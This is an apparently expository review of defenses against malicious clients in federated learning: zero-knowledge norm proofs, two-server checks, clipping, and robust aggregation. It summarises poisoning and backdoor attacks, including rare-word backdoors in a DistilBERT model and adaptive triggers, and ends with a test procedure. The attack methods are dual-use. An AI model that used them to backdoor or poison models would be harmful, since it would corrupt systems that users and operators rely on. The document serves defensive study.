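On a laptop, the L2 proofs added about 79 seconds per round for a model with 273,000 parameters and 235 seconds for one with 818,000. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower. The client's total upload was only 1% to 5% larger than under secure aggregation without checks, at about half a megabyte per round for the smaller model. Verifying the proofs of 500 clients took 131 seconds for vectors of 262,000 16-bit entries, but the laptop ran out of memory at twice that length.

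These measurements are for ACORN-detect, which aborts the round when a check fails and cannot always tell which client cheated. A malicious client can no longer replace the model, but it can stop training by failing the check. With 500 clients per round, about 39% of rounds include at least one malicious client if 0.1% of phones are malicious, and more than 99% do if 1% are.

A second version, ACORN-robust, finds the cheating clients and removes their updates. Pairs of clients commit to the masks they share, so the server can detect a mismatch as long as one of the two is honest. ACORN-robust takes more rounds of communication, and Bell and colleagues did not benchmark it. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, give a figure of 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients.

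Armadillo also removes cheating clients but always needs three rounds. Clients encrypt their updates with short keys, the server adds up the encrypted updates, and a second, much smaller aggregation recovers the sum of the keys. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust. The tested settings assume at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out. The server must follow the protocol.

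Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo also question the claims that RoFL and ACORN protect clients from a malicious server. They argue that the security proofs do not hold once the norm checks are added, while Bell and colleagues say they prove ACORN-detect secure. The Armadillo paper compares its protocol with a corrected version of ACORN-detect, so anyone implementing ACORN-detect should check which version they are using.

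### Checking norms with two servers

The proofs take much less work if two organizations run the servers and do not share what they receive. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) uses this arrangement. Each client splits every entry of its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. With a modulus of 101, it could split 7 into 60 and 48, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and adding the two totals with the same modulus gives the sum of the updates.

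The servers can use their shares to check the sum of squares modulo a fixed number, but they face the same wraparound problem as RoFL. PINE detects wraparound with random tests. Each test multiplies every entry by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adds up the results. The sum is almost always small for an honest update. The malicious entry of 45 from the earlier example would give −45, 0 or 45, so a test misses it only when the multiplier is 0. About 50 repetitions reduce the chance of accepting an overlong update to roughly one in $2^{50}$.

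A client that builds its proof offline could keep trying until one passes, so Rothblum and colleagues advise making the chance that a false proof passes small enough to allow for this. Reducing it to one in $2^{100}$ roughly doubles the added communication, which is 0.49% for a million parameters and 0.13% for ten million. Earlier exact methods for two servers added more than 1,500%. These percentages are relative to an upload of 64 bits per parameter, so a client with a million parameters still sends 8 megabytes. The figures come from calculation and operation counts, not from tests on phones.

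An inexact norm check can leave the model open to attack. An earlier two-server method with low communication could accept updates with 50 times the allowed norm. With 30 clients and a norm threshold of 3, an attacker could then move the model by 5 in one round instead of 0.1, which is enough to replace it.

| | RoFL | ACORN-detect | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | One | One | Two that do not collude |
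| Client's added work for an L2 check | 157 to 514 seconds for 262,000 parameters | About 79 seconds for 273,000 parameters, on a laptop | About 43 million multiplications for 1 million parameters |
| Client's upload per round | 75 MB for 262,000 parameters | 0.5 MB for 273,000 parameters | 8 MB for 1 million parameters |
| Largest model evaluated with an L2 check | 818,000 parameters (extrapolated) | 818,000 parameters | 10 million parameters (calculated) |
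| Norm check | Exact | Exact | Exact, with a tiny chance of error |

The main obstacle to using PINE is finding a second operator. Lycklama and colleagues talked with companies and report that organizations have struggled to set up servers that do not collude, even with help from an outside non-profit.

*VeilFL* (2026), a system for anonymous federated learning, has two verifiers run PINE on every submission. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) scales every update to the same length and has clients commit to each entry and to the original norm. Its extended version adds a proof that the scaled update's norm is close to the target, because rounding can make an exact match impossible. Rounding changes each entry by at most half a unit, so it changes the norm by at most $\sqrt{d}/2$ for $d$ entries. With a million entries and a target norm of $2^{15}$, the change is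 at most about 1.5% of the target.

### Clipping inside attested hardware

The server could also clip the updates in a protected area of memory that its operator cannot read. Some processors can run a program in such an area and sign a statement identifying the program, which is called attestation. A client could check this statement and encrypt its update so that only that program can read it. The program would then decrypt the updates, clip them, add noise and release only the result. Clients would not have to create proofs, and a malicious client could not skip the clipping. The program could also compute the median norm directly. However, clients have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to attacks. Someone also has to inspect the program, because attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is correct.

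### Who clips and who can check

| Arrangement | Who clips | Who can check | What a cheating client can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server sees every update | Server | Server | Send an update of norm $C$ in any direction |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | Each client | Nobody | Send an update of any length and replace the model |
| RoFL with an L2 bound | Each client | Server, from a proof | Send an update of norm $C$, or force the server to abandon a round with false masks |
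| RoFL with sampled entries | Each client | Server, for a random sample of entries | Exceed the limit in a few entries, usually without detection |
| ACORN-detect | Each client | Server, from a proof | Send an update of norm $C$, or make the round abort |
| ACORN-robust and Armadillo | Each client | Server, from a proof | Send an update of norm $C$, as long as cheating clients stay below the tolerated share |
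| PINE | Each client | Two servers together | Send an update of norm $C$ |
| Attested hardware | Program in protected memory | The same program | Send an update that the program clips to norm $C$ |

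## Why clipping became the standard baseline for production systems

Clipping changes a federated learning system less than any other defense. The server still computes an average, each client still sends one vector, and systems with client-level differential privacy already clip every update. The claim that clipping also gives production systems enough protection is harder to check than these practical advantages, because it depends on how many clients an attacker can control.

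### What the alternatives cost

Averaging $n$ updates with $d$ parameters each takes about $nd$ additions. Clipping adds one pass over each update to measure its norm and another to scale it, so the work stays proportional to $nd$. Many other defenses compare the updates with one another. Krum, for example, measures the distance between every pair of updates and keeps only the update closest to its neighbors. Gboard's 6,500 clients per round form about 21 million pairs, so measuring the distances takes at least 3,250 times as much work as adding up the updates.

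Clipping also needs little memory, because the server can clip each update as it arrives, add it to a running total and discard it. For a Gboard model with a 20,000-word vocabulary and 4.4 million parameters, the total takes up about 18 megabytes. A trimmed mean sorts 6,500 values for every parameter, one from each update. If the server stores all the updates first, they take up about 114 gigabytes.

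*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared these rules by accuracy and computation. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 without an attack, with 1,000 clients whose data differ. The paper gives the computation for averaging and clipping as proportional to $d$, which counts only one update, so the last column multiplies by $n$ where needed to make the rows comparable.

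| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Averages all updates | 86.6% | $dn$ |
| Norm clipping | Shortens long updates, then averages | 86.6% | $dn$ |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter, then averages | 86.6% | $dn \log n$ |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several updates chosen by Krum's distance test | 86.2% | $dn^2$ |
| DnC | Removes outliers along the direction in which updates vary most | 86.1% | $dn$ |
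| Median | Takes the median of each parameter | 84.2% | $dn \log n$ |
| Bulyan | Selects updates with Krum, then trims each parameter | 81.1% | $dn^2$ |
| CRFL | Clips the model, adds noise and certifies predictions | 64.1% | $dn$ |
| Krum | Keeps one update | 46.9% | $dn^2$ |

Clipping matches plain averaging on both measures. The table also lists clipping's theoretical robustness as "not established", while the trimmed mean, the median and the Krum family have convergence proofs.

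Measured times can differ from these growth rates. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 17 defenses against 15 attacks, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed the defenses on a small digit-recognition model. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the median took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long. *SoK* describes clipping methods as time-efficient.

### Secure aggregation and privacy

The median and Krum's distance tests need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Clipping treats each update separately, so a phone can clip its own update before masking it. Google did this for the two Gboard models that it trained with secure aggregation. According to Xu and colleagues, each phone clips its update and then applies a random rotation, which spreads the update's length evenly over its entries. After the rotation, no entry is likely to be too large for the modular arithmetic.

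In their algorithm, the server never checks that a phone clipped its update. If a phone has been modified, the bound therefore depends on Google's other protections or on the proofs described in the previous section. Those proofs take a lot of computation, so clipping with secure aggregation takes little computation only if the operator trusts the phones' software.

Client-level differential privacy requires clipping even if the operator isn't worried about attackers. Google has already accepted the accuracy loss and the work of choosing a threshold for Gboard, so it gets protection against malicious updates with large norms without further accuracy loss or tuning.

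### How many clients an attacker can control

Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, had all of them take part in every round, and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They argue for much lower limits:

- **Data poisoning:** at most 0.1% of clients, since the attacker only has to influence the data on a device.
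- **Model poisoning:** at most 0.01% of clients, since the attacker has to break into each device and control its training software.

The argument for these limits is mostly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, rent access to a network of hacked phones, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with frequent changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that anyone with those skills would make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider who could reach 10% of clients through the app could probably control the server too, which would make any defense run by the server useless.

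For Gboard as a whole, 0.01% of phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. But Google trains separate models for different languages and regions, with populations that Xu and colleagues estimate at 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. For the European Portuguese model, 0.01% is about 83 phones, which would cost about $2,100, and 1% is about 8,300 phones, or $210,000. The attacker would still have to make the phones look like ordinary devices in that region and pass Google's checks. The cost argument is therefore strong for the whole app but weaker for a small language.

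The paper also considers eight kinds of attack, which differ in whether the attacker poisons data or the model, whether the attacker can see the current model, and whether the attack happens once or repeatedly. It treats two as realistic. In one, an attacker poisons data once, before training, without seeing the model. In the other, an attacker controls a device, sees each model the device receives, and adapts the attack. Querying a phone's keyboard doesn't help the first kind of attacker, because the keyboard's suggestions don't come from the model being trained.

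### The attack and the simulations

Shejwalkar and colleagues built a model-poisoning attack called projected gradient ascent, which aims to lower overall accuracy:

1. The malicious client starts from the current model $w_t$ and trains in the wrong direction, so that the loss on normal data goes up. Call the result $w'$.
2. It scales the change so that its norm equals the clipping threshold $C$, which the attacker is assumed to know:

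$$\Delta' = C\,\frac{w' - w_t}{\lVert w' - w_t \rVert}$$

Clipping leaves this update unchanged. Against Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, the attacker instead searches for the scaling that does the most damage without the rule removing the update. Plain averaging sets no limit on the update's length, and the paper suggests scaling it by a factor of $10^{20}$.

For data poisoning, the malicious clients mislabel their examples. They either swap labels in a fixed way, such as 0 for 9 and 1 for 8, or train a substitute model and give each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. More mislabeled data produces an update with a larger norm, so the attackers also create extra examples by adding noise to existing ones.

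| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten letters and digits | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Purchase, shopping records in 100 classes | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

These systems are much larger than those in most earlier work, but small compared with Gboard. At the 0.01% limit, the CIFAR-10 system would have 0.1 malicious clients, so the simulation presumably set how often an attacker appears rather than the number of attackers.

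### How rarely the server samples an attacker

If a share $p$ of all clients is malicious and the server picks $n$ clients at random, the probability that a round includes at least one malicious client is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The table gives this probability for the round sizes in the simulations and for Gboard.

| Malicious share | 25 clients per round | 50 clients per round | 6,500 clients per round |
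|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 4.9% | over 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% | practically 100% |

At the 0.01% limit, the FEMNIST server therefore picks a malicious client about once every 200 rounds, or two to three times in the whole run. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this sampling makes cross-device federated learning inherently robust, even with plain averaging.

That explanation doesn't apply to large rounds. With 6,500 clients per round, almost half of the rounds would include an attacker, and under plain averaging one long enough update can ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that selecting more clients per round made model poisoning worse under plain averaging but made no noticeable difference under the other rules.

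Clipping is effective at any round size. Malicious clients can push the model by at most $\eta p C T$ on average over $T$ rounds, however many clients take part in each (see the section on clipping). With $p = 0.01\%$, $\eta = 1$ and 500 rounds, the limit is $0.05C$, or a twentieth of one full-length update. With $p = 0.1\%$ and 5,000 rounds, it is $5C$.

### Results for plain averaging

The paper's claim that plain averaging is highly robust needs caution because its own FEMNIST figures conflict with it. Accuracies below are percentages, and those marked "about" are calculated by subtracting the stated losses.

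| Passage in the paper | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Results section | 82.3 | about 77 | about 80 |

The introduction reports a loss of 10 points from model poisoning and 2 from data poisoning, while the results section reports losses of about 2 and 5, which reverses the order of severity. The introduction also reports that model poisoning caused losses of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on Purchase, so a 2-point loss on FEMNIST should not be taken as typical.

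The measure of damage also favors plain averaging, because Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. They write that under plain averaging, one malicious client stops all further learning as soon as the server selects it. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 92% of FEMNIST runs would include at least one, and half of all runs would by round 139. The highest accuracy may therefore come from a round before the attack, while the final model is useless. An operator who keeps old copies of the model could return to a good one, but would have to notice the problem and would face it again later.

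Data poisoning did much less damage when the attackers had a realistic amount of data. The losses above come from malicious clients with 20,000 mislabeled examples each on FEMNIST, where an honest client has about 20. When poisoned datasets were up to 1,000 times the honest average and at most 1% of clients were malicious, the loss on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible under every rule, including plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data each client can use. Such a limit doesn't stop model poisoning, because an attacker who controls the device can ignore it.

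### Results with clipping

With clipping, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets when the share of malicious clients stayed within the paper's limits of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. With 1% malicious clients, the loss was still below 1 point in most settings. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did about as well, so their extra computation gave no visible added protection. With 10% malicious clients on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping.

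Clipping did less well in the long runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious and used the strongest model-poisoning attack against each rule. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while clipping lost less than 5 points of accuracy. This fits the calculation above, in which a small malicious share can add up to several full-length updates. Deployed models often train for thousands of rounds, so the long run may be more relevant to a keyboard model than the 500-round runs.

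Lycklama and colleagues provide separate evidence that clipping leaves attackers little reason to break into devices. With the threshold at 1.5 times the median norm, they found that data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy that model poisoning did on both of their tasks.

Clients in cross-silo systems take part in every round, so rare sampling doesn't protect these systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated one with 50 organizations and found that data poisoning had a negligible effect even with plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning, arguing that a bank or hospital is bound by contract, runs professionally maintained software and would risk prosecution. An operator who doubts that this is enough to deter its partners cannot rely on these results.

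### Objections to the evidence

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which they consider a greater threat to production systems because a competitor could gain from an unnoticed accuracy loss of a few points. But they acknowledge in their background section that mislabeled data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defenses, and the same kind of mislabeling does not reduce overall accuracy even without a defense. An accuracy loss below 1 point therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor was planted. Sampling each client rarely limits how much a backdoor attacker can change a clipped model, but a backdoor on rare inputs may need only a small change.

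The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are expert judgments drawn from surveys and discussions among specialists, including at a Google workshop in 2020, not from counts of compromised phones. A large error in these limits would matter little for the results with clipping, which barely changed at 1%, 100 times the model-poisoning limit, but it would undermine the results for plain averaging.

The limits would fail completely if attackers could create fake accounts cheaply. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr explain in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) that an attacker can run many simulated Android phones on one computer and fully control each of them. Studies of fake clients usually assume that they make up more than 10% of all clients. With clipping, 10% of clients can push the model 1,000 times as fast as 0.01% can. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found data poisoning effective against clipping when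 the share of malicious clients was around 10%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before deploying federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that apps such as Gboard and Siri have adequate protection, but see a risk for apps built on other companies' software, social networks with many fake users, and devices such as cameras and routers. Houmansadr co-wrote both papers, so the second is partly a qualification of his own earlier work. The second paper also describes a mixed attack, in which a generative model produces more data like the real data from a few hacked devices, and fake clients use the result to build more convincing malicious updates. An operator who cannot verify devices should therefore plan for a share of malicious clients much larger than 0.1%.

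Some of the evidence also comes from Google, which runs these systems and would benefit if an inexpensive defense were enough. Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, who co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board* with two university researchers, worked there. Kairouz also co-wrote the report on Gboard and the paper by Sun and colleagues that popularized clipping as a defense. However, people who run such systems know best how many clients take part and how phones are protected, and the two university researchers had published strong attacks themselves. *Back to the Drawing Board* uses public datasets, so others can repeat its experiments, but the limits it assumes on attackers matter most to its conclusion and are harder for outsiders to check.

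### Where clipping ranks in the 2025 benchmark

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested conditions far outside those limits. Their systems had 20 or 50 clients, all of which took part in every round, so even one attacker was at least 2% of the total. They trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, varying whether clients had similar data and whether they made one or several local passes over it. The table gives percentages averaged over all these settings. The totals in the last column vary because some defenses failed to run on CIFAR-10.

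| Measure | Plain averaging | Clipping | Best defense | Rank of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | 62.4 | 77.9 | 92.0 (FLTrust) | 3rd of 17 |
| Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 65.4 | 72.0 (FLTrust) | 7th of 16 |
| Attack success under data poisoning, MNIST | 76.7 | 75.6 | 18.8 (FLTrust) | 15th of 17 |
| Attack success under data poisoning, CIFAR-10 | 57.9 | 54.5 | 8.6 (Multi-Krum) | joint 10th of 15 |

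Clipping defended fairly well against attempts to ruin the model. When clients' data differed, Zhang and colleagues placed it in a second tier with DnC, with an average accuracy of around 66%, well behind FLTrust at about 80%. Clipping did almost nothing against targeted attacks, which in this benchmark include backdoors that combine poisoned data with changes to local training. If 20% of clients are malicious in every round, they can push a clipped model by $0.2C$ per round, which is 2,000 times the average push under the 0.01% limit.

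The clipping thresholds may also have mattered, because clipping depends heavily on tuning, as the digit tests by Naseri and colleagues showed. The benchmark keeps the thresholds in its code's configuration files and mostly follows the original papers.

The defenses that beat clipping are hard to use with phones. FLTrust compares every update with one that the server trains on its own clean data, which it may not have. Multi-Krum and FLAME, the filtering system of Nguyen and colleagues, compare the updates with one another. All three require the server to see individual updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. A group of 20 hospitals could use them if its members agreed to show the server their updates, and the benchmark's results suggest that the group should consider them.

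### What operators report using

Mozaffari and colleagues write that federated learning applications use only averaging to aggregate updates in practice, because it is efficient. Google's published account of Gboard is consistent with this, though Google also used clipping and noise. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, which means that Google clipped every update and averaged the results with noise. Deployments may have changed since then. Google's stated reason for clipping was privacy, so Gboard shows that clipping works across millions of phones but not that Google chose it to stop attackers.

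## Testing the defense against attacks that stay within the bound

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor can scale every update to exactly the clipping threshold, as Shejwalkar and colleagues' untargeted attackers did, so that clipping leaves it unchanged. The defense then works only if updates of that size are too weak to plant the backdoor once they are averaged with the honest ones, but for several kinds of backdoor they are strong enough.

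### Why a short update can be enough

An attacker needs a large update to replace the whole model in one round, but a much smaller one to change the model's answer on a few unusual inputs, especially if honest clients never train on such inputs. Sun and colleagues tested a harder case for the attacker, in which honest clients could hold correctly labeled copies of the targeted 7s.

*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) was a direct reply. Its edge-case backdoors target inputs that rarely appear in ordinary training data, so honest clients' updates do little to counteract the attack. The European 7s in Lycklama and colleagues' test worked for the same reason. According to Li and colleagues, weak DP can suppress edge-case backdoors, but it lowers main-task accuracy.

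In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) reran the edge-case attack against clipping on four image datasets. In each round the server discarded the largest and smallest norms and used the average of the rest as the threshold. This clearly weakened the edge-case attack and other older attacks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. It failed on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, where the attacker wanted the model to read images resembling 7s as 1s. Honest updates on FEMNIST had a norm of about 1.2 at round 10, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so the attacker could send updates about four times as large. A threshold that follows honest norms can therefore be tight for one task and too loose for another. The attacker's goal on FEMNIST was also easier to reach because a 7 already looks a little like a 1.

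### Backdoors that touch few parameters

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Training changes a word's embedding very little if the word never appears in the text. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) studies attackers who change only the embeddings of a few rare, meaningless words. Honest clients barely change those embeddings, so averaging shrinks the malicious change, but the honest updates don't reverse it.

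One experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. One of the 100 clients was malicious, and ten clients took part in each round, so the attacker took part in about five of the 50 rounds. Without a defense, the model put 87% to 98% of the posts containing the trigger words in the attacker's topic, depending on how much the clients' data differed. Main-task accuracy barely changed. On a simpler task with two labels, backdoor accuracy was above 90% after 200 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, although the attacker took part only about twice. Making a model write a chosen news headline was harder. With 3% malicious clients, the model produced exactly that headline for 63% of the triggered inputs, and with 5%, for 85%.

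Yoo and Kwak chose the defense settings as an operator would, looking for values that did not reduce main-task accuracy. For clipping, they chose a threshold of 0.5, which slowed the backdoor a little but left its final accuracy nearly the same as without clipping. The same threshold greatly weakened ordinary data poisoning, which changes all the model's parameters. For noise, they chose a standard deviation of 0.0005. Doubling it to 0.001 noticeably hurt the main task and still left a backdoor accuracy of about 75%.

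A rough calculation suggests why the noise hurt the main task rather than the backdoor. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, and each embedding has 768 of them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on every parameter has a norm of about 8, but the part that falls on any one embedding has a norm of only 0.03. The main task depends on all the parameters, so all the noise affects it, while the attacker can use the whole clipping threshold of 0.5 on the few embeddings that matter to the backdoor.

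The server in these experiments also used momentum, adding 90% of its previous step to each new one. In the usual form of momentum, an update keeps moving the model in later rounds, and its total effect is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ times its immediate effect. With ten clients per round, a threshold of 0.5 and a server learning rate of 1, one malicious update moves the model by up to 0.05 immediately and 0.5 in total. Momentum amplifies honest updates by the same factor, so the attacker gains no relative advantage, but an operator calculating a limit on the total effect of malicious updates has to include this factor.

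### Backdoors that last between appearances

An attacker who takes part only occasionally needs the backdoor to survive until the next appearance. Suppose each appearance pushes the model by $s$, the attacker appears every $f$ rounds, and honest training removes a fraction $r$ of the accumulated push in each round. The push remaining just after an appearance then levels off at

$$\frac{s}{1-(1-r)^f}$$

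With $s = 0.1$ and the attacker taking part every ten rounds, the push levels off at 0.15 if honest training removes 10% of it per round and at 1.05 if honest training removes 1%. The push is seven times as large in the second case, although the attacker's updates have the same norm.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) is an attack designed to lower $r$. It puts most of the malicious change into parameters that honest clients rarely update, so later rounds overwrite less of the backdoor.

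Later tests suggest that this helps only attackers who can submit many malicious updates. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reran Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, for 50 rounds. One malicious client achieved a backdoor accuracy below 1% even without a defense. Ten malicious clients reached 64% without a defense, but only 3% against a clipping threshold of 1.0. Longer attacks gave results similar to those in the original paper. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) also found that a single Neurotoxin client did no better than a single ordinary attacker, though Lian and colleagues caution that they had to adapt the method and may have weakened it.

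### Triggers fitted to the model

In the attacks above, the trigger stays fixed and the model has to learn it. An attacker can also adjust the trigger to suit the current model, so the model has less to learn and the update can have a smaller norm.

Qiao and colleagues trained a small network to add a different faint pattern to each image, so that the model's internal features for the altered image resemble those of the attacker's chosen class. The clipping that weakened the older attacks had less effect on this one, and backdoor accuracy on FEMNIST still ended above 98%. People could see the pattern on the black-and-white images but not on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet. When the researchers allowed only very weak patterns, backdoor accuracy dropped almost to zero on several datasets. So the attacker gets a shorter update by altering the input more.

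Qin and colleagues' attack, DOPA, uses one malicious client among 100, and that client has no information about the server's defense. It fits its trigger to several simulated versions of the model so that the trigger keeps working as honest clients change the shared model. On average, the client takes part in five of the 50 attacked rounds. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack ended. A3FL is an earlier attack that also adapts its trigger, and FLAME is the filtering, clipping and noise system of Nguyen and colleagues.

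| Attack | Malicious clients | No defense | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.1 | Differential privacy noise | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 23.7 | 97.5 | 8.1 |
| A3FL | 5 | 100 | 100 | 79.4 | 100 | 17.9 |
| DOPA | 1 | 100 | 100 | 90.6 | 100 | 99.1 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.1 stopped most of the A3FL attack by a single client, but DOPA still succeeded 91% of the time. With ten equally weighted clients per round and a server learning rate of 1, five updates of norm 0.1 can move the model by at most 0.05 in total. A change that small seems unlikely to give a network a new behavior. The trigger may instead exploit a weakness the model already had, since image classifiers respond strongly to certain patterns even without a planted backdoor. In that case,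 no limit on updates could stop the attack. Applying the trigger to a model trained without malicious clients would settle the question, but the main comparison lacks this control.

DOPA's backdoor accuracy stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under some robust aggregation rules, and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must be able to alter the model's inputs to use DOPA's trigger. Edge-case backdoors work on natural inputs, so they don't require this.

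### A test procedure

Published results depend on the task, the threshold and how often the attacker participates, so an operator cannot use them to predict how a particular system will behave. The following procedure uses several items from the reporting checklist of Lian and colleagues, who reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by groups of clients.

1. Train the system without attackers, once with plain averaging and once with each defense setting. Record main-task accuracy, accuracy for the smallest groups of users, and the norms of honest updates. Apply every trigger from the later tests to these clean models, to find out how often it works without an attack. Also check which numbers the defense processes. In Lian and colleagues' first runs, the defenses also processed batch-normalization statistics, which are running averages that a network stores alongside its trained weights. This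 broke their CIFAR-10 defense experiments, and they had to repeat them.

2. Assume that the attacker knows the threshold, and have malicious clients train so that their updates just fit. Test a common input and a rare one as targets, a rare word if the model processes text, and a trigger fitted to the model. Tune the attacker as carefully as the defense. Lian and colleagues first tuned the length of malicious training for only one of the attacks they compared. On small networks, another attack then appeared to be up to 56 percentage points weaker, but it was at least as strong once they tuned both.

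3. Vary the malicious share and the number of rounds in which attackers take part. A fixed schedule, with one attacker at the average interval for the malicious share, makes settings easier to compare. Random selection is closer to real use but varies more. One malicious client among 100, with ten per round, appears five times in 50 rounds on average, and between two and eight times in about 90% of runs. Record how often attackers actually took part. Include an attack in a single round and one in every round.

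4. Vary the threshold, for example from half the median honest norm to twice the median. Retune the server learning rate for each value. Plot backdoor accuracy against main-task accuracy, so that it is clear how much protection each lost point of accuracy gives.

5. At every threshold, compare clipping alone with clipping plus noise. Without this comparison an operator may credit the noise with protection that comes from the threshold, which was the difficulty with Naseri and colleagues' results on digits. Increase the noise until main-task accuracy falls noticeably.

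6. Remove the attackers and continue training with honest clients. Measure backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy right away and after 25, 50 and 100 rounds, and for longer if the deployed model will keep training. Twelve of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed did not measure this. Keep clipping switched on, because it also shortens the honest updates that might repair the model, so a strict threshold could make a backdoor last longer.

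7. Repeat each setting with different random seeds and report every run. If all five of five paired runs favor the same setting, the two-sided sign test still gives a p-value of 0.0625. Six out of six give 0.03.

The average push per round does not depend on the number of clients per round, but with only ten simulated clients per round, the push comes in fewer and larger steps. The operator should therefore also run a few tests with as many clients per round as the hardware allows.

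### Signs of failure

Some patterns in the results mean that clipping and noise are not protecting the model, even if the average backdoor accuracy looks acceptable:

- Backdoor accuracy is nearly the same with and without clipping, as in the test with rare words. The malicious updates were already short enough.
- Backdoor accuracy falls only at settings that also damage the main task.
- The defense stops backdoors on common inputs but not on rare ones. Honest clients are then providing much of the protection.
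- Backdoor accuracy keeps rising with each appearance of the attacker. A longer training run would probably give a worse result than the test.
- Backdoor accuracy barely falls after the attackers leave.
- An average of 50% comes from runs close to 0% and runs close to 100%. Lian and colleagues often saw backdoors either take hold or fail completely, so the average described none of the runs.

If a trigger also works on a model trained without attackers, the weakness is in the model itself, and changing the clipping threshold will not fix it.

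### What filtering adds to clipping

Clipping ignores an update's direction, which FLAME's filter checks. Lian and colleagues compared FLAME with clipping and noise alone, and with two other defenses, on CIFAR-10. They used 100 clients, ten per round, with four malicious clients that the server selected at random during 200 rounds. The malicious clients either all used the same full trigger or each trained on one piece of it.

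| Defense | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy, full trigger | Backdoor accuracy, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted (full trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 86.6% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% |
| FLAME | 81.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% | 22% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 64% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5% |

Clipping plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 reduced main-task accuracy by less than one point. Compared with clipping and noise, FLAME cut the success of the full trigger by more than half, but main-task accuracy was five points lower. On the easier MNIST digits, clipping and noise were enough to hold backdoor accuracy to 0.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, the full trigger succeeded 66% of the time against clipping and noise, but less than 3% of the time against each of the other three defenses.

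In 875 runs, Lian and colleagues found that attacks that split a trigger among several clients appear stronger than attacks by one client mostly because they use more attackers. Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. The effect of adding attackers is consistent with the influence bound for clipping, which grows with the number of malicious clients. The *BackFed* benchmark, which gives both kinds of attack the same share of malicious clients, found the split version weaker. *BackFed* attributes this to random selection, which keeps the attackers from taking part in the same rounds. A defense test should therefore compare attacks with equal numbers of malicious clients.

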